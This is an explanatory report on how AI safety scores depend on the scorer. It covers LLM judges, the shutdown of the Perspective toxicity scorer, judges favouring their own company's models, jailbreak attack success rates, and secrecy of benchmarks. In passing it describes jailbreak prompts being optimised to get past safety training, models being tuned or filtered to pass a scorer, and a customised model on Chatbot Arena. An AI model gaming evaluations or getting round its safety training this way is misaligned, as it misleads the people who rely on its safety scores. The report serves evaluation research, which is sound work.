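Li tested this on chatbot replies and summaries, using real scores from Gemini models. Li replaced one Gemini judge with another mid-stream, as a provider might do without notice. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on replies and 50 of 60 on summaries, and never attributed it to the product. A stricter scoring prompt was harder to handle because it also made the product look worse. With a long waiting period, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on replies and all 120 on summaries.

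The method needs many anchors. These results come from 200 anchors, with one scored for every five new outputs. In a test with an artificially harsher judge, using 50 anchors and scoring them a quarter as often, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. When both the judge and the product have changed, the method attributes the change to the judge, so the company has to check the product separately. Anchors about medical advice also may not show that the judge has changed how it scores outputs involving copyright.

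Contreras could use the 226 human-labelled replies from the Aymara study as anchors, but outsiders can't, because he didn't publish them.

### What remains after a shutdown

None of these methods works once the scorer is shut down. Jigsaw is closing Perspective because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. The company offers no direct help with moving to another service. Researchers who already have access can score their saved texts until 31 December 2026, but those without an account can no longer get one because Jigsaw stopped accepting requests after February.

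Hartmann and colleagues used the remaining time to build an archive. Between May and August 2026 they sent Perspective the texts from 77 datasets and got scores for 5.9 million of them. About 265,000 other records failed, mostly in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. The archive gives all six scores for each text, with an identifier and the time of the request. Perspective doesn't provide a version number, so the request time has to serve as one. If Jigsaw retrained the scorer in July, the archive would contain scores from two releases, and users would have to work out from the dates which release produced each score.

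Hartmann and colleagues published no texts, to respect licences and privacy. Users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may have disappeared. Other collections can fill small gaps. AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts* page, part of a Stanford database, lists item-level responses for 42 models from HELM. According to the page, HELM used five continuations per prompt, while the original test used 25. The most toxic of 25 continuations will usually be more toxic than the most toxic of five, so the results aren't comparable even with an identical scorer.

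The archive includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare the dataset's scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. Anyone who builds a new toxicity scorer can run it on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective.

Nobody will be able to get a Perspective score for a model released in 2027. The archive also can't recover the releases of Perspective that earlier researchers used, or explain why it gave German text such high toxicity scores. A model trained on the archived scores to imitate Perspective would copy its errors and add new ones. Converting old scores to a new scale also has limits. In Zhang and Yang's study, a linear conversion between versions of Qwen or Gemma explained less than 8% of the variation between texts in how much their scores changed. Researchers could sometimes use such a conversion to compare averages, but not to work out what label Perspective would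 have given a particular reply.

### What a replacement would need

Hartmann and colleagues set out ten requirements for a successor, each in response to something that went wrong.

| Requirement | What the successor should do | The problem with Perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every release a version that researchers can cite | It had no public version number |
| Validity | State what it measures and where it stops applying | Researchers used it for hate speech and political incivility |
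| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and earlier messages | It scored each text in isolation |
| Uncertainty | Give scores that reflect how far people agree | Its scores didn't reflect agreement among raters |
| Languages | Report accuracy separately for each language | It treated languages unevenly |
| Independence | Be open source and separate from the systems it grades | One company controlled it, and it graded models trained on its labels |
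| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and labelling instructions to audit | Outsiders couldn't trace its biases |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected and record their disagreements | It averaged disagreements away |
| Accountability | Undergo regular independent audits and publish the fixes | Systematic errors could go undetected |
| Sustainability | Have several funders | It depended on one |

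Seven of these would suit any scorer. Context is specific to abusive language, while uncertainty and legitimacy matter only where people disagree about what the score should mean. People clearly disagree about what a safety score should mean, as the psychologists in EMPATH showed.

Some of the requirements conflict. A scorer that accounts for who is speaking needs personal data about that person, and publishing details about the raters could expose them too. Hartmann and colleagues also don't estimate what a successor would cost, so it's hard to judge how realistic the plan is.

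They found no available classifier that meets both of the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind "omni-moderation-latest", an option in its free moderation service. A researcher who switches to it from Perspective would again depend on a free service that one company can change without notice. Open models such as Llama Guard avoid this problem, but the user has to supply a written policy, and researchers rarely give their policies version numbers either.

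A company can hand over a tool instead of closing it, as Meta did in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, to MLCommons. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models for each language and the instructions it gave to raters. With the models, researchers could score new texts after the shutdown. If Jigsaw included the older releases, researchers could also repeat the studies that used those releases.

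## How much does the result depend on which scorer is used?

Researchers who lose access to a closed scorer have to switch to another one, and the new scorer may give the same replies a very different safety score. In most experiments that compare scorers, the safest and least safe models keep their places in the ranking, while models in the middle often swap places. The percentage scores can change much more than the ranking does.

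Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, took five public safety benchmarks, each with its own prompts and its own scorer. They collected one reply to every prompt from each of 13 open models, then gave every reply to all five scorers. These are the results for the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions:

| Scorer | What it counts as unsafe | Replies labelled unsafe |
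|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Almost any answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific, convincing help | 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Substantial compliance with a request that breaks the policy | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. The 16-point spread between them therefore comes from their instructions and scales.

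Khan and Hadfield-Menell also ranked the 13 models under each combination of prompts and scorer, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it failed nearly every response. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two abliterated models were always among the four least safe. But WiroAI-Finance, a model adapted for financial questions, moved by as many as nine places. Some of that movement comes from the prompts, which also varied. For eight of the 13 models, changing the scorer moved the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did.

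Even rewording a scorer's instructions can change the results. For *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. The judge applied each version to the same replies from six models. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, though it was the least safe model under all 12 versions. The order of other models changed. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet under one version (7.9% versus 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% versus 16.8%).

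Copyright had the largest swing, at 39.6 points, while no other subject swung by more than 5.4. Copyright is also one of the ten policies in the Aymara study.

### Different ideas of "safe"

Scorers often disagree because they apply different standards. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six LLM judges answer six yes-or-no questions about replies from GPT-4o-mini. They asked whether each reply was safe, helpful and culturally sensitive, and whether it refused, gave warnings and explained itself. Of the English prompts, 300 asked for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as an estimate of someone's credit score, and 56 concerned violence, crime and other obvious harms.

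On the obvious harms, pairs of judges agreed about safety 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters, was 0.60. On advice and decisions, pairs agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Most of the judges passed nearly all of these replies, so they would often have agreed by chance, and the alpha implies a chance rate of about 75%.

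The main exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave most of these replies a failing grade on the grounds that any such advice from a language model is unsafe. That is a defensible policy, but a team using Haiku as its scorer would report a far lower safety score than a team using one of the others. The experiment used only one target model, so it shows that the choice of scorer changes the level of the scores, but not whether it changes how models rank.

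The judges found refusals much easier to recognise, with an alpha of 0.90 on the obvious harms for whether a reply refused. Partial answers are harder to score because the scorer has to decide how much help is too much.

Some tasks, such as translation, also make it unclear whose message the reply contains. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, describe a model that translated a French sentence praising smoking into Chinese without adding a warning. Their policy counts this reply as unsafe because it repeats the harmful message. One scorer they tested failed the reply and another passed it, perhaps because the second classified it as an ordinary translation.

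A scorer may also have a label for uncertain cases. Qwen3Guard, another scorer in the same study, can label a reply "disputed". The published error rates imply that, for the same replies to disguised harmful requests, Qwen3Guard's unsafe rate is about 15% if disputed replies count as safe and about 24% if they count as unsafe.

Replies can also sound harmful while being useless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that one type of attack had a 96% success rate when the scorer only looked for refusal phrases but 2.7% when an LLM judge also considered whether the replies were specific and convincing. Changing the scorer reversed the ranking of attack methods, moving that type from first place to last. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six scoring methods, most of them using the same judge model, and found large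 differences in their agreement with human labels. The best methods split the judgement into smaller questions.

### Judges from the target model's own company

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether models favour replies from their own company. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and collected a reply to each from four models. A good reply would acknowledge the missing information, express uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged all 200 replies, and the table shows the percentage each considered appropriate.

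| Target model | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge | Gemini 3.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94 | 94 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86 | 78 | 67 | 64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 84 | 78 | 74 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 56 | 72 |

Both the scores and the ranking changed with the judge. Claude ranked first under every judge, but GPT-5.5 ranked second under its own judgement, tied for second under Claude's, third under Grok's and last under Gemini's. Its clear second place depended on a single reply out of 50, so the drop in its score from 86% to 64% is stronger evidence that the choice of judge matters than the drop in rank is.

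GPT-5.5 rated its own replies 16 points higher than the other judges did on average. It also rated the other three models' replies about 5 points higher, which leaves roughly 11 points that general leniency can't explain. The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

To check whether this could be chance, Afrasyab tried all 24 ways of matching the four judges to the four target models. The preference was strongest in the real matching, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1/24, or about 4%. This is moderate evidence that judges favour their own company's model on average. For GPT-5.5 alone, the preference could still be chance. The judges may also favour replies written in their own style, whichever company made the model.

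A judge's preference for its own company's models doesn't always matter much. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark that uses images as well as text, tested 12 models with two judges, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B. Three of the 12 were from the same family as one of the judges. When only the unrelated judge scored those three, none moved more than two places in the ranking. The choice of judge had a larger effect on the measured attack success rate, which on one of the benchmark's two parts was 33.1% with GPT-5 nano and 24.0% with Qwen.

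Choosing a judge from a company that made none of the target models is a sensible precaution, but readers can check this only if the study names its judge.

### When attack success rates aren't comparable

Many safety studies report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attempt to bypass a model's safety training succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing two such rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable things and measure them accurately.

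They describe a study that reported 89% success for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. The new method generated 392 replies to each request and used a model to pick the most promising one, while the rival method got a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is

$$1 - 0.99^{392} = 0.98.$$

A method with many attempts can therefore look far better without being any more effective per attempt. Changing the scorer wouldn't fix this.

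Their second condition can fail even when the scorer is equally accurate on each model, because it may make different kinds of errors. In their example, attacks on two models truly succeed half the time, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. Yet the expected measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures follow if the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% on the first model, and 76% and 84% on the second:

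$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

$$0.5 \times 0.76 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.46.$$

A scorer with the opposite pattern of errors would reverse the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a similar case from an earlier study, in which two scorers often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made that error with other models.

Results depend more on the scorer when the prompts are badly chosen. One set of supposedly harmful prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A scorer that counts any answer as a failure will mark a helpful reply as unsafe, while one that checks for harmful details will pass it. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of ten prompts about political activities in the same set would clearly lead to a breach of OpenAI's policy if a model complied.

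### Studies in which scorers agreed

Some studies found that changing the scorer made little difference. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge 9,250 replies from five models, none of them made by Anthropic. GPT-4o then judged 250 of the replies and agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them. One judge labelled 21 replies unsafe and the other 19. A person who labelled 185 replies without seeing Claude's labels also agreed closely with Claude (kappa 0.86).

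This is good evidence that the overall unsafe rate doesn't depend on which of these two judges is used. The individual labels are less certain. Of the 250 replies, both judges flagged 14 as unsafe, one flagged another seven, and the other flagged another five, so they disagreed on 12 of the 26 replies that at least one of them flagged. Zhou and colleagues didn't report whether using the second judge would change the ranking of the five models, and with only 50 replies per model it would have been hard to tell.

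*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), a study of cybersecurity benchmarks, found even closer agreement. After GPT-5.4 had graded 437,508 stored answers from nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 regraded them, and the two judges agreed on 99.6%. Their rankings of the models had a correlation of 0.98, which for nine models means that one adjacent pair swapped places. GPT-5.4 ranked first under both judges, and its score was only 0.22 points higher when it graded itself.

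*EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how well models recognise and respond to physical risks. It had two additional judges rescore five models. No score moved by more than 1.5 points, and only three closely matched models changed order.

The type of question probably explains much of this. The cybersecurity tasks include true-or-false questions, and the judges in EmbodiSafety could compare replies with reference answers. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, different benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. The Aymara study's prompts are deliberately borderline, and its lowest scores are on privacy and impersonation, so its results probably depend more on the scorer than these cybersecurity results do.

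### When agreement reflects shared errors

Two scorers can agree because they are both right or because they make the same mistake. If each misses 20% of unsafe replies and their errors are unrelated, only 4% of unsafe replies will get past both. If they miss the same replies, that figure rises to 20%, and comparing the two scorers will not expose those errors.

Yang and colleagues found both disagreements and shared errors among seven open safety classifiers. They tested the classifiers on 35,508 replies that four models gave to disguised harmful requests in Chinese. A panel of stronger language models provided the reference labels, and three experts checked samples. According to those labels, about 20% of the replies were unsafe.

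The classifiers caught between 23% and 64% of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged between 3% and 69% of the safe ones. These error rates imply that WildGuard would label about 7% of the replies unsafe, YuFeng-XGuard about 23%, and PolyGuard about 64%. YuFeng-XGuard's figure is almost right, but it missed more than a third of the unsafe replies and wrongly flagged enough safe ones to offset them. Yang and colleagues don't report how each classifier would rank the four target models, but they published every label, so anyone can calculate the rankings.

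All seven classifiers missed at least 73% of unsafe replies when the unsafe message was scattered through the text. A majority vote would usually have missed them too. Language models assigned most of the reference labels, so those labels might also contain shared errors.

The medical study found a similar problem with ordinary replies. Two independent clinicians rated 50 of them without seeing the judges' labels. All four judges had approved 31 of these replies, but one clinician rejected eight of the 31 and the other rejected five. Both clinicians rejected all six replies that all four judges had rejected. Unanimous judges therefore seem to have been more trustworthy when they rejected a reply than when they approved it, though with so few replies this is only suggestive. The clinicians also disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50. Afrasyab suggests that one may have wanted a model to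 ask questions before giving any advice, while the other accepted advice with suitable conditions.

Agreement between scorers is more reassuring when they come from different companies and were trained on different labels, and when people have checked some of the replies on which the scorers agree.

### What a second, open scorer can establish

Researchers may be able to get a second opinion from an open model instead of another closed service. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 language models on 2,458 yes-or-no criteria that people had already checked. For research reports, the open model Kimi K2.6 had a balanced accuracy of 92.2%, close to the 94.7% of the best closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For coding tasks, Kimi scored 84.3% and the best closed model, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. The choice of open model matters a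 lot, though, because Llama 3.1 8B was barely better than guessing on the research reports. Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous criteria, and borderline safety policies are probably harder to apply than the criteria that remained.

If a vendor publishes its policy and the replies but keeps its scorer secret, a researcher can run an open scorer on the same policy and replies and compare the results. If the original labels are also public, the researcher can find every reply on which the scorers disagree. If they disagree on 10% of replies and each reply has a correct label, each disagreement means at least one scorer is wrong, so at least one must have an error rate of 5% or more. Agreement doesn't show that either scorer is accurate, because both could be wrong about the same replies.

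The replies on which the scorers disagree are good ones for people to label. If Contreras released all 4,520 replies with their labels and an open scorer agreed with 95% of the labels, there would be 226 disagreements, as many replies as one person has already labelled for the study. But if people checked only those, and both scorers were wrong on 5% of the other 4,294 replies, about 215 errors would go unnoticed, so the researcher should also ask people to label a random sample of the replies on which the scorers agree.

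If the models rank the same under an open scorer, the ranking is less likely to come from a quirk of the closed one. If the ranking changes, the closed scorer may still be the better of the two, and only a comparison with careful human labels can show which is better. The open scorer also can't reveal the closed scorer's hidden instructions or measure harms that a vendor's prompts never tested. But anyone can save its weights and repeat the comparison after the closed service has shut down.

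## Why are scorers and test items kept secret?

Outsiders can run a second scorer on a vendor's replies only if the vendor releases them, and vendors have some good reasons for not releasing everything. Developers might train their models on published test prompts, or tune them to satisfy a scorer they can inspect. Some test material could help people cause harm. The vendor may also need to sell the scorer to stay in business. These reasons apply to different parts of a study, and most of them stop applying over time.

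### Training on the test

A model that saw the test questions during training can score well from memory. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a 2023 example in which GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems from the website Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Similarly, a model could learn to refuse the exact requests in a safety test but still answer them when users word them differently.

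Developers could train their models on published prompts, which is a good reason to hide the prompts, and any replies that reveal them, for as long as someone uses them to test new models. Hiding them doesn't protect existing results, because training a model in 2027 can't change the replies that an older model gave in 2025. Contreras withheld his prompts to keep developers from training on them, but Aymara's software can write new prompts for the next study, so he could release the old ones.

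Authors can release the labels without the texts even sooner, as long as they shuffle the rows first. Otherwise, a company that logged the prompts in order could match each one to its label.

Retired prompts can still help developers if the new prompts resemble them. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* with data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. As the researchers raised the share of Arena data used to fine-tune a model from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set of similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits for other tasks were limited. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items scored by a language model, so the experiment isn't evidence about the leaderboard itself.

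Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada similarly worries that developers will use released items to generate more training data like them, so it recommends withholding a large part of any test set. For safety tests, though, this kind of training can be partly useful, because a model trained on thousands of varied requests about poisons may really have become more careful about them.

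Developers can still receive prompts that are hidden from readers, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send the prompts to a company that hosts it. The hosts of Contreras's closed target models therefore received the prompts that his readers can't see. Such companies may also be able to store the prompts they receive. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed published research and found that researchers testing closed models had repeatedly exposed test data to OpenAI on terms that allowed the company to train on it. Technical protections exist, and Google DeepMind (2026) has piloted one that hides an outside tester's prompts from Google.

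Government agencies, as well as commercial vendors, can keep test items secret. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers can't see. The programme starts with image analysis rather than safety.

### Tuning a model to the scorer

A developer with a copy of the scorer could run it on every reply before the user sees it and block the replies that would fail. Ghosh and colleagues give this as the reason for hiding the details of AILuminate's scorer. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 unsafe replies in 1,000, and the scorer recognises 45 of them. With the scorer as a filter, users see only five unsafe replies, so the chatbot is safer. But its safety score is 100%, and the test can't detect the remaining five or distinguish this chatbot from a safer one.

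The risk that developers will train a model to pass the test justifies hiding the scorer's weights, and anything else that would let them rebuild it, until the owner retires that release. It doesn't justify hiding the version number or the error rates on a human-labelled sample, because neither would help a developer pass.

Whether to keep the rubric secret is harder to decide. Developers who know AILuminate's rule on medical disclaimers can train their models to add a disclaimer to every reply. But that is a weakness in the rule, and keeping the rule secret would mainly stop readers from noticing the weakness.

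Truong and colleagues review economic models in which hiding part of a scoring rule reduces gaming. In one model, the people being assessed know two possible ways of weighting several measures but not which one will be used, so they have to work on all the measures. This partly hidden rule can work better than any fully open one if those people dislike risk and know better than the assessor which measures are easy for them.

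In other models in the review, secrecy backfires. Groups that pool what they learn about a hidden rule can gain an advantage over everyone else, and an assessor who misjudges what people believe about the rule can get less accurate results. These findings are a reason to doubt that more secrecy always reduces gaming, though they don't come from actual AI benchmarks.

Developers can also tune a model to a scorer they can't copy. On Chatbot Arena, visitors score the models, and their general tastes are easy to learn. In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena later said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". The Decoder reported that the ordinary version did much worse.

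### Material that could cause harm

The risk of misuse is usually a better reason to hide replies than to hide prompts. A correct reply to a request for a nerve gas recipe might teach someone how to make the gas, which the request alone would not do. HarmBench and AILuminate both publish harmful requests.

Prompts that get round a model's safety training are an exception. Ghosh and colleagues report that, in an exploratory study for AILuminate, the company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of such prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. Publishing the improved prompts would save attackers that work.

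How long the secrecy should last depends on the material. A weapon recipe is still dangerous after the test is retired, so it should stay secret indefinitely. A prompt that defeats a safety measure becomes less useful once developers fix the weakness, although people can keep running old open models without the fix.

Canada's guidance suggests sharing dangerous material only with vetted recipients who need it. Everyone else would get a description of how the testers made and checked the dataset, and perhaps some harmless synthetic examples. Scores for individual items could usually be shared too, without the items' text. But most safety studies also contain plenty of harmless material that doesn't need these restrictions, such as invented lyrics for an Adele album.

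### Selling the scorer

Vendors have a commercial case for secrecy, although Canada's guidance doesn't list commercial value as a reason to withhold material. Good tests take a lot of work and go out of date. MLCommons chose three suppliers from more than 25 candidates to provide AILuminate's 24,000 prompts, and volunteers then checked samples for realism.

MLCommons (2026) plans to measure how well each prompt distinguishes between models, replace the ones that no longer do, and check that all 12 hazard categories still have enough prompts. Qualified people will review the cases that are hard to score automatically. MLCommons also needs agreements with AI companies, whose abuse detection would otherwise react to thousands of dangerous-looking requests. MLCommons is a non-profit with sponsors, but a company that did the same work and released everything for free on the first day might never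 recover its costs.

Companies have a commercial reason to hide a scorer's weights, internal instructions and unused prompts for as long as they sell them. That is a poor justification for hiding a version number, error rates, or the replies and labels behind a published study. A competitor could train a model on published labels, but a few thousand from one study would probably be of limited use.

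Hiding test prompts from developers makes a good result more convincing. Commercial secrecy gives readers no extra reason to believe a score, because it only protects the vendor's income from competitors.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, criticise companies that sell training data and also run private leaderboards. Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards, does both. It advertises custom tests "enabling precise improvements via new training data", and Bansal and Maini point out that its customers have included OpenAI and Cohere, whose models it also ranks. Such a company could favour its clients deliberately, or bias could arise unintentionally if the people who write a client's training data also judge the client's model.

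Bansal and Maini simulated the innocent version, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for the staff of two companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set of answers. Both copies then answered 805 new queries, and GPT-4o and Claude each judged the results.

| Judge | Preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers | Preferred the model trained on Claude's answers |
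|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 | 396 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 | 489 |

The judges clearly differ, but the experiment can't show which of them is biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, but both figures come from the same 93-vote difference, divided by different totals. The bias is nearly all Claude's if the two models are equally good, but all GPT-4o's if the second model should have received 489 votes.

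The simulation makes the worry plausible but doesn't show that the effect occurs in any real leaderboard. Bansal and Maini say they don't see it in SEAL's rankings. (Maini also works at DatologyAI, a data-curation company.) They recommend that private evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties, which wouldn't reveal any test items or anything about the scorer.

### Private content and public design

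Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and its design public. The content consists of the prompts, the correct answers, the rule for marking replies and the method of combining scores. The design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

They place HELM, the Stanford benchmark, at the open end for both content and design, and SEAL at the closed end for both, although Scale AI publishes its general methods. Chatbot Arena falls in between. They class its content as mostly private because visitors keep writing new prompts, but they also write that its operators release all the prompts, replies and votes. Both can be true if new prompts are secret until someone uses them and public afterwards. A safety benchmark could likewise publish its prompts after retiring them.

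One model for AI benchmarks with secret test items is the SAT, the American university admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes studies of how well SAT scores predict university grades. A safety benchmark would need similar evidence that models with worse scores cause more harm in use, which is much harder to collect.

Truong and colleagues sensibly propose keeping a test's content private and making its design public, but this doesn't settle what to do with an LLM judge's rubric. They count the rule for marking replies as content and scoring criteria as design, and the rubric is both. Publishing it seems better, because readers need it to know what "safe" means, and the vendor can still keep the judge model's weights private.

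### What AILuminate makes public

AILuminate comes fairly close to this proposal. MLCommons publishes the hazard definitions, the grading arithmetic, its guidance for raters, and the software that runs the tests. Its *Technical Users* page lists four versions of the test.

| Version | Prompts | Scorer | Can developers publish the results under MLCommons' name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open, such as Llama Guard | No |
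| Offline practice | 12,000, mostly on request | Open | No |
| Online practice | 12,000, mostly on request | Private | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | Private | Yes |

MLCommons' documents are inconsistent about which prompts are public. According to two of its web pages, all 12,000 practice prompts are public, but Ghosh and colleagues say that only a tenth are and that the rest are available on request. The *Technical Users* page also describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test. According to the paper and MLCommons' announcement of the demo, they come from the practice set, which is more likely because publishing official prompts would defeat the purpose of hiding the rest.

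The public prompts can help detect whether a model was trained on them. MLCommons drew the public practice set and the secret official set at random from the same pool, so a model should do about equally well on both. If it failed 3% of the official prompts but only 1.5% of the 1,200 public ones, the gap would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. MLCommons could publish both percentages for every model, using the same scorer, without revealing any secret prompts.

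MLCommons also forbids developers from training a model to selectively refuse the tested topics, and requires the system they advertise to match the one it tested. Developers who break these rules can be permanently banned. The rules matter because the online practice test uses the official scorer, so a developer could run it repeatedly and keep whatever changes raise the score, even without seeing how the scorer works.

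According to MLCommons, AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity in BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, while the median for the 26 benchmarks assessed was 5. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the paper that introduced it, says that an earlier MLCommons benchmark inspired it and that many of its criteria came from work on AILuminate, so the high score is less impressive than it sounds. Sponsors could also choose to have their models included in the first published results, and the paper's contributors include employees of Google and Meta, whose models were among those tested. Neither fact is evidence of bias, but outsiders can't check the official labels for it.

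### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Even a fairly open leaderboard can omit important results. In early 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 unreleased Meta models on Chatbot Arena, shortly before the company launched Llama 4. Arena publishes scores only for publicly available models, so a company could test many versions and release the one that scored best.

This helps a company even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. If the standard error of a score is $\sigma$, the best of $N$ equal versions will on average score too high by

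$$1.5\sigma \text{ for } N = 10, \quad \text{and} \quad 2.0\sigma \text{ for } N = 27.$$

Singh and colleagues report confidence intervals that imply a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 versions would gain about 20 points from luck.

To test this on the real leaderboard, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't address the complaint that a company can benefit from this noise by seeing both scores and publishing only the higher one.

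Arena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' largest figures come from a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena says the result depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. Its own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes come in. Arena also argues that helping companies find the version people like best is good. That is reasonable if readers only want to know what voters like, but the Llama 4 case shows that the voters' favourite may not be the model the public gets.

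Singh and colleagues also disagree with Arena about fairness. They describe an undisclosed policy that benefited a few large companies, and they found no academic lab testing models privately. Arena says that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer can use it if there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

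Another disagreement is mostly about which models count as open. Arena objected to a claim that open models make up 8.8% of the leaderboard, and put the figure at 40.9%. The paper puts the share of the data at 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for other models with downloadable weights. Together these make 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score and suggest limiting each company to three private versions at a time. Arena promised a smaller change. If a company tests more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena will mark the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes.

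LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* says that anyone can audit the rankings because the code is open and the operators release data, but an auditor with the code couldn't see how many unpublished versions a company had tried. Disclosing that number would reveal no prompts and nothing about how a scorer works, so there is little reason to hide it. LMArena could show it next to each score, and MLCommons could do the same with the number of practice runs before an official grade.

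## Can a secret scorer be checked without being published?

An outsider can check some things about a scorer without seeing how it works, but those checking it often have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. A test needs both the AI company's model weights and the outside tester's prompts, and each side wants to keep its own part hidden.

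They define the problem with sets. Let $P_M$ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ the information it requires from the tester. $P_E$ and $R_E$ are the same things for the tester. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side requires something that the other wants to hide:

$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset.$$

A tester needs to know exactly which version of a model it is testing. The owner may prefer to be vague, either because naming the exact version could reveal technical details or because vagueness would let it submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more permissive one. The owner may also want to see the prompts its model failed so that it can fix the model, but the tester wants to reuse those prompts next year.

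Bucknall and colleagues include scoring methods among the things a tester may want to hide. A study with a closed scorer can involve even more parties, since one company may own the scorer, another the target model and a third the prompts. Readers have none of the three but still have to decide whether to believe the result.

### How a secure enclave works

Whoever runs a computer can normally read what is on it. When a language model runs on a rented machine, the prompts, replies and weights are unencrypted in memory, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out. A secure enclave is a protected part of the processor and memory that even the machine's operator can't read. It can also prove to outsiders which software it is running, a process called remote attestation.

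The proof relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file produces a completely different hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process, which goes roughly like this:

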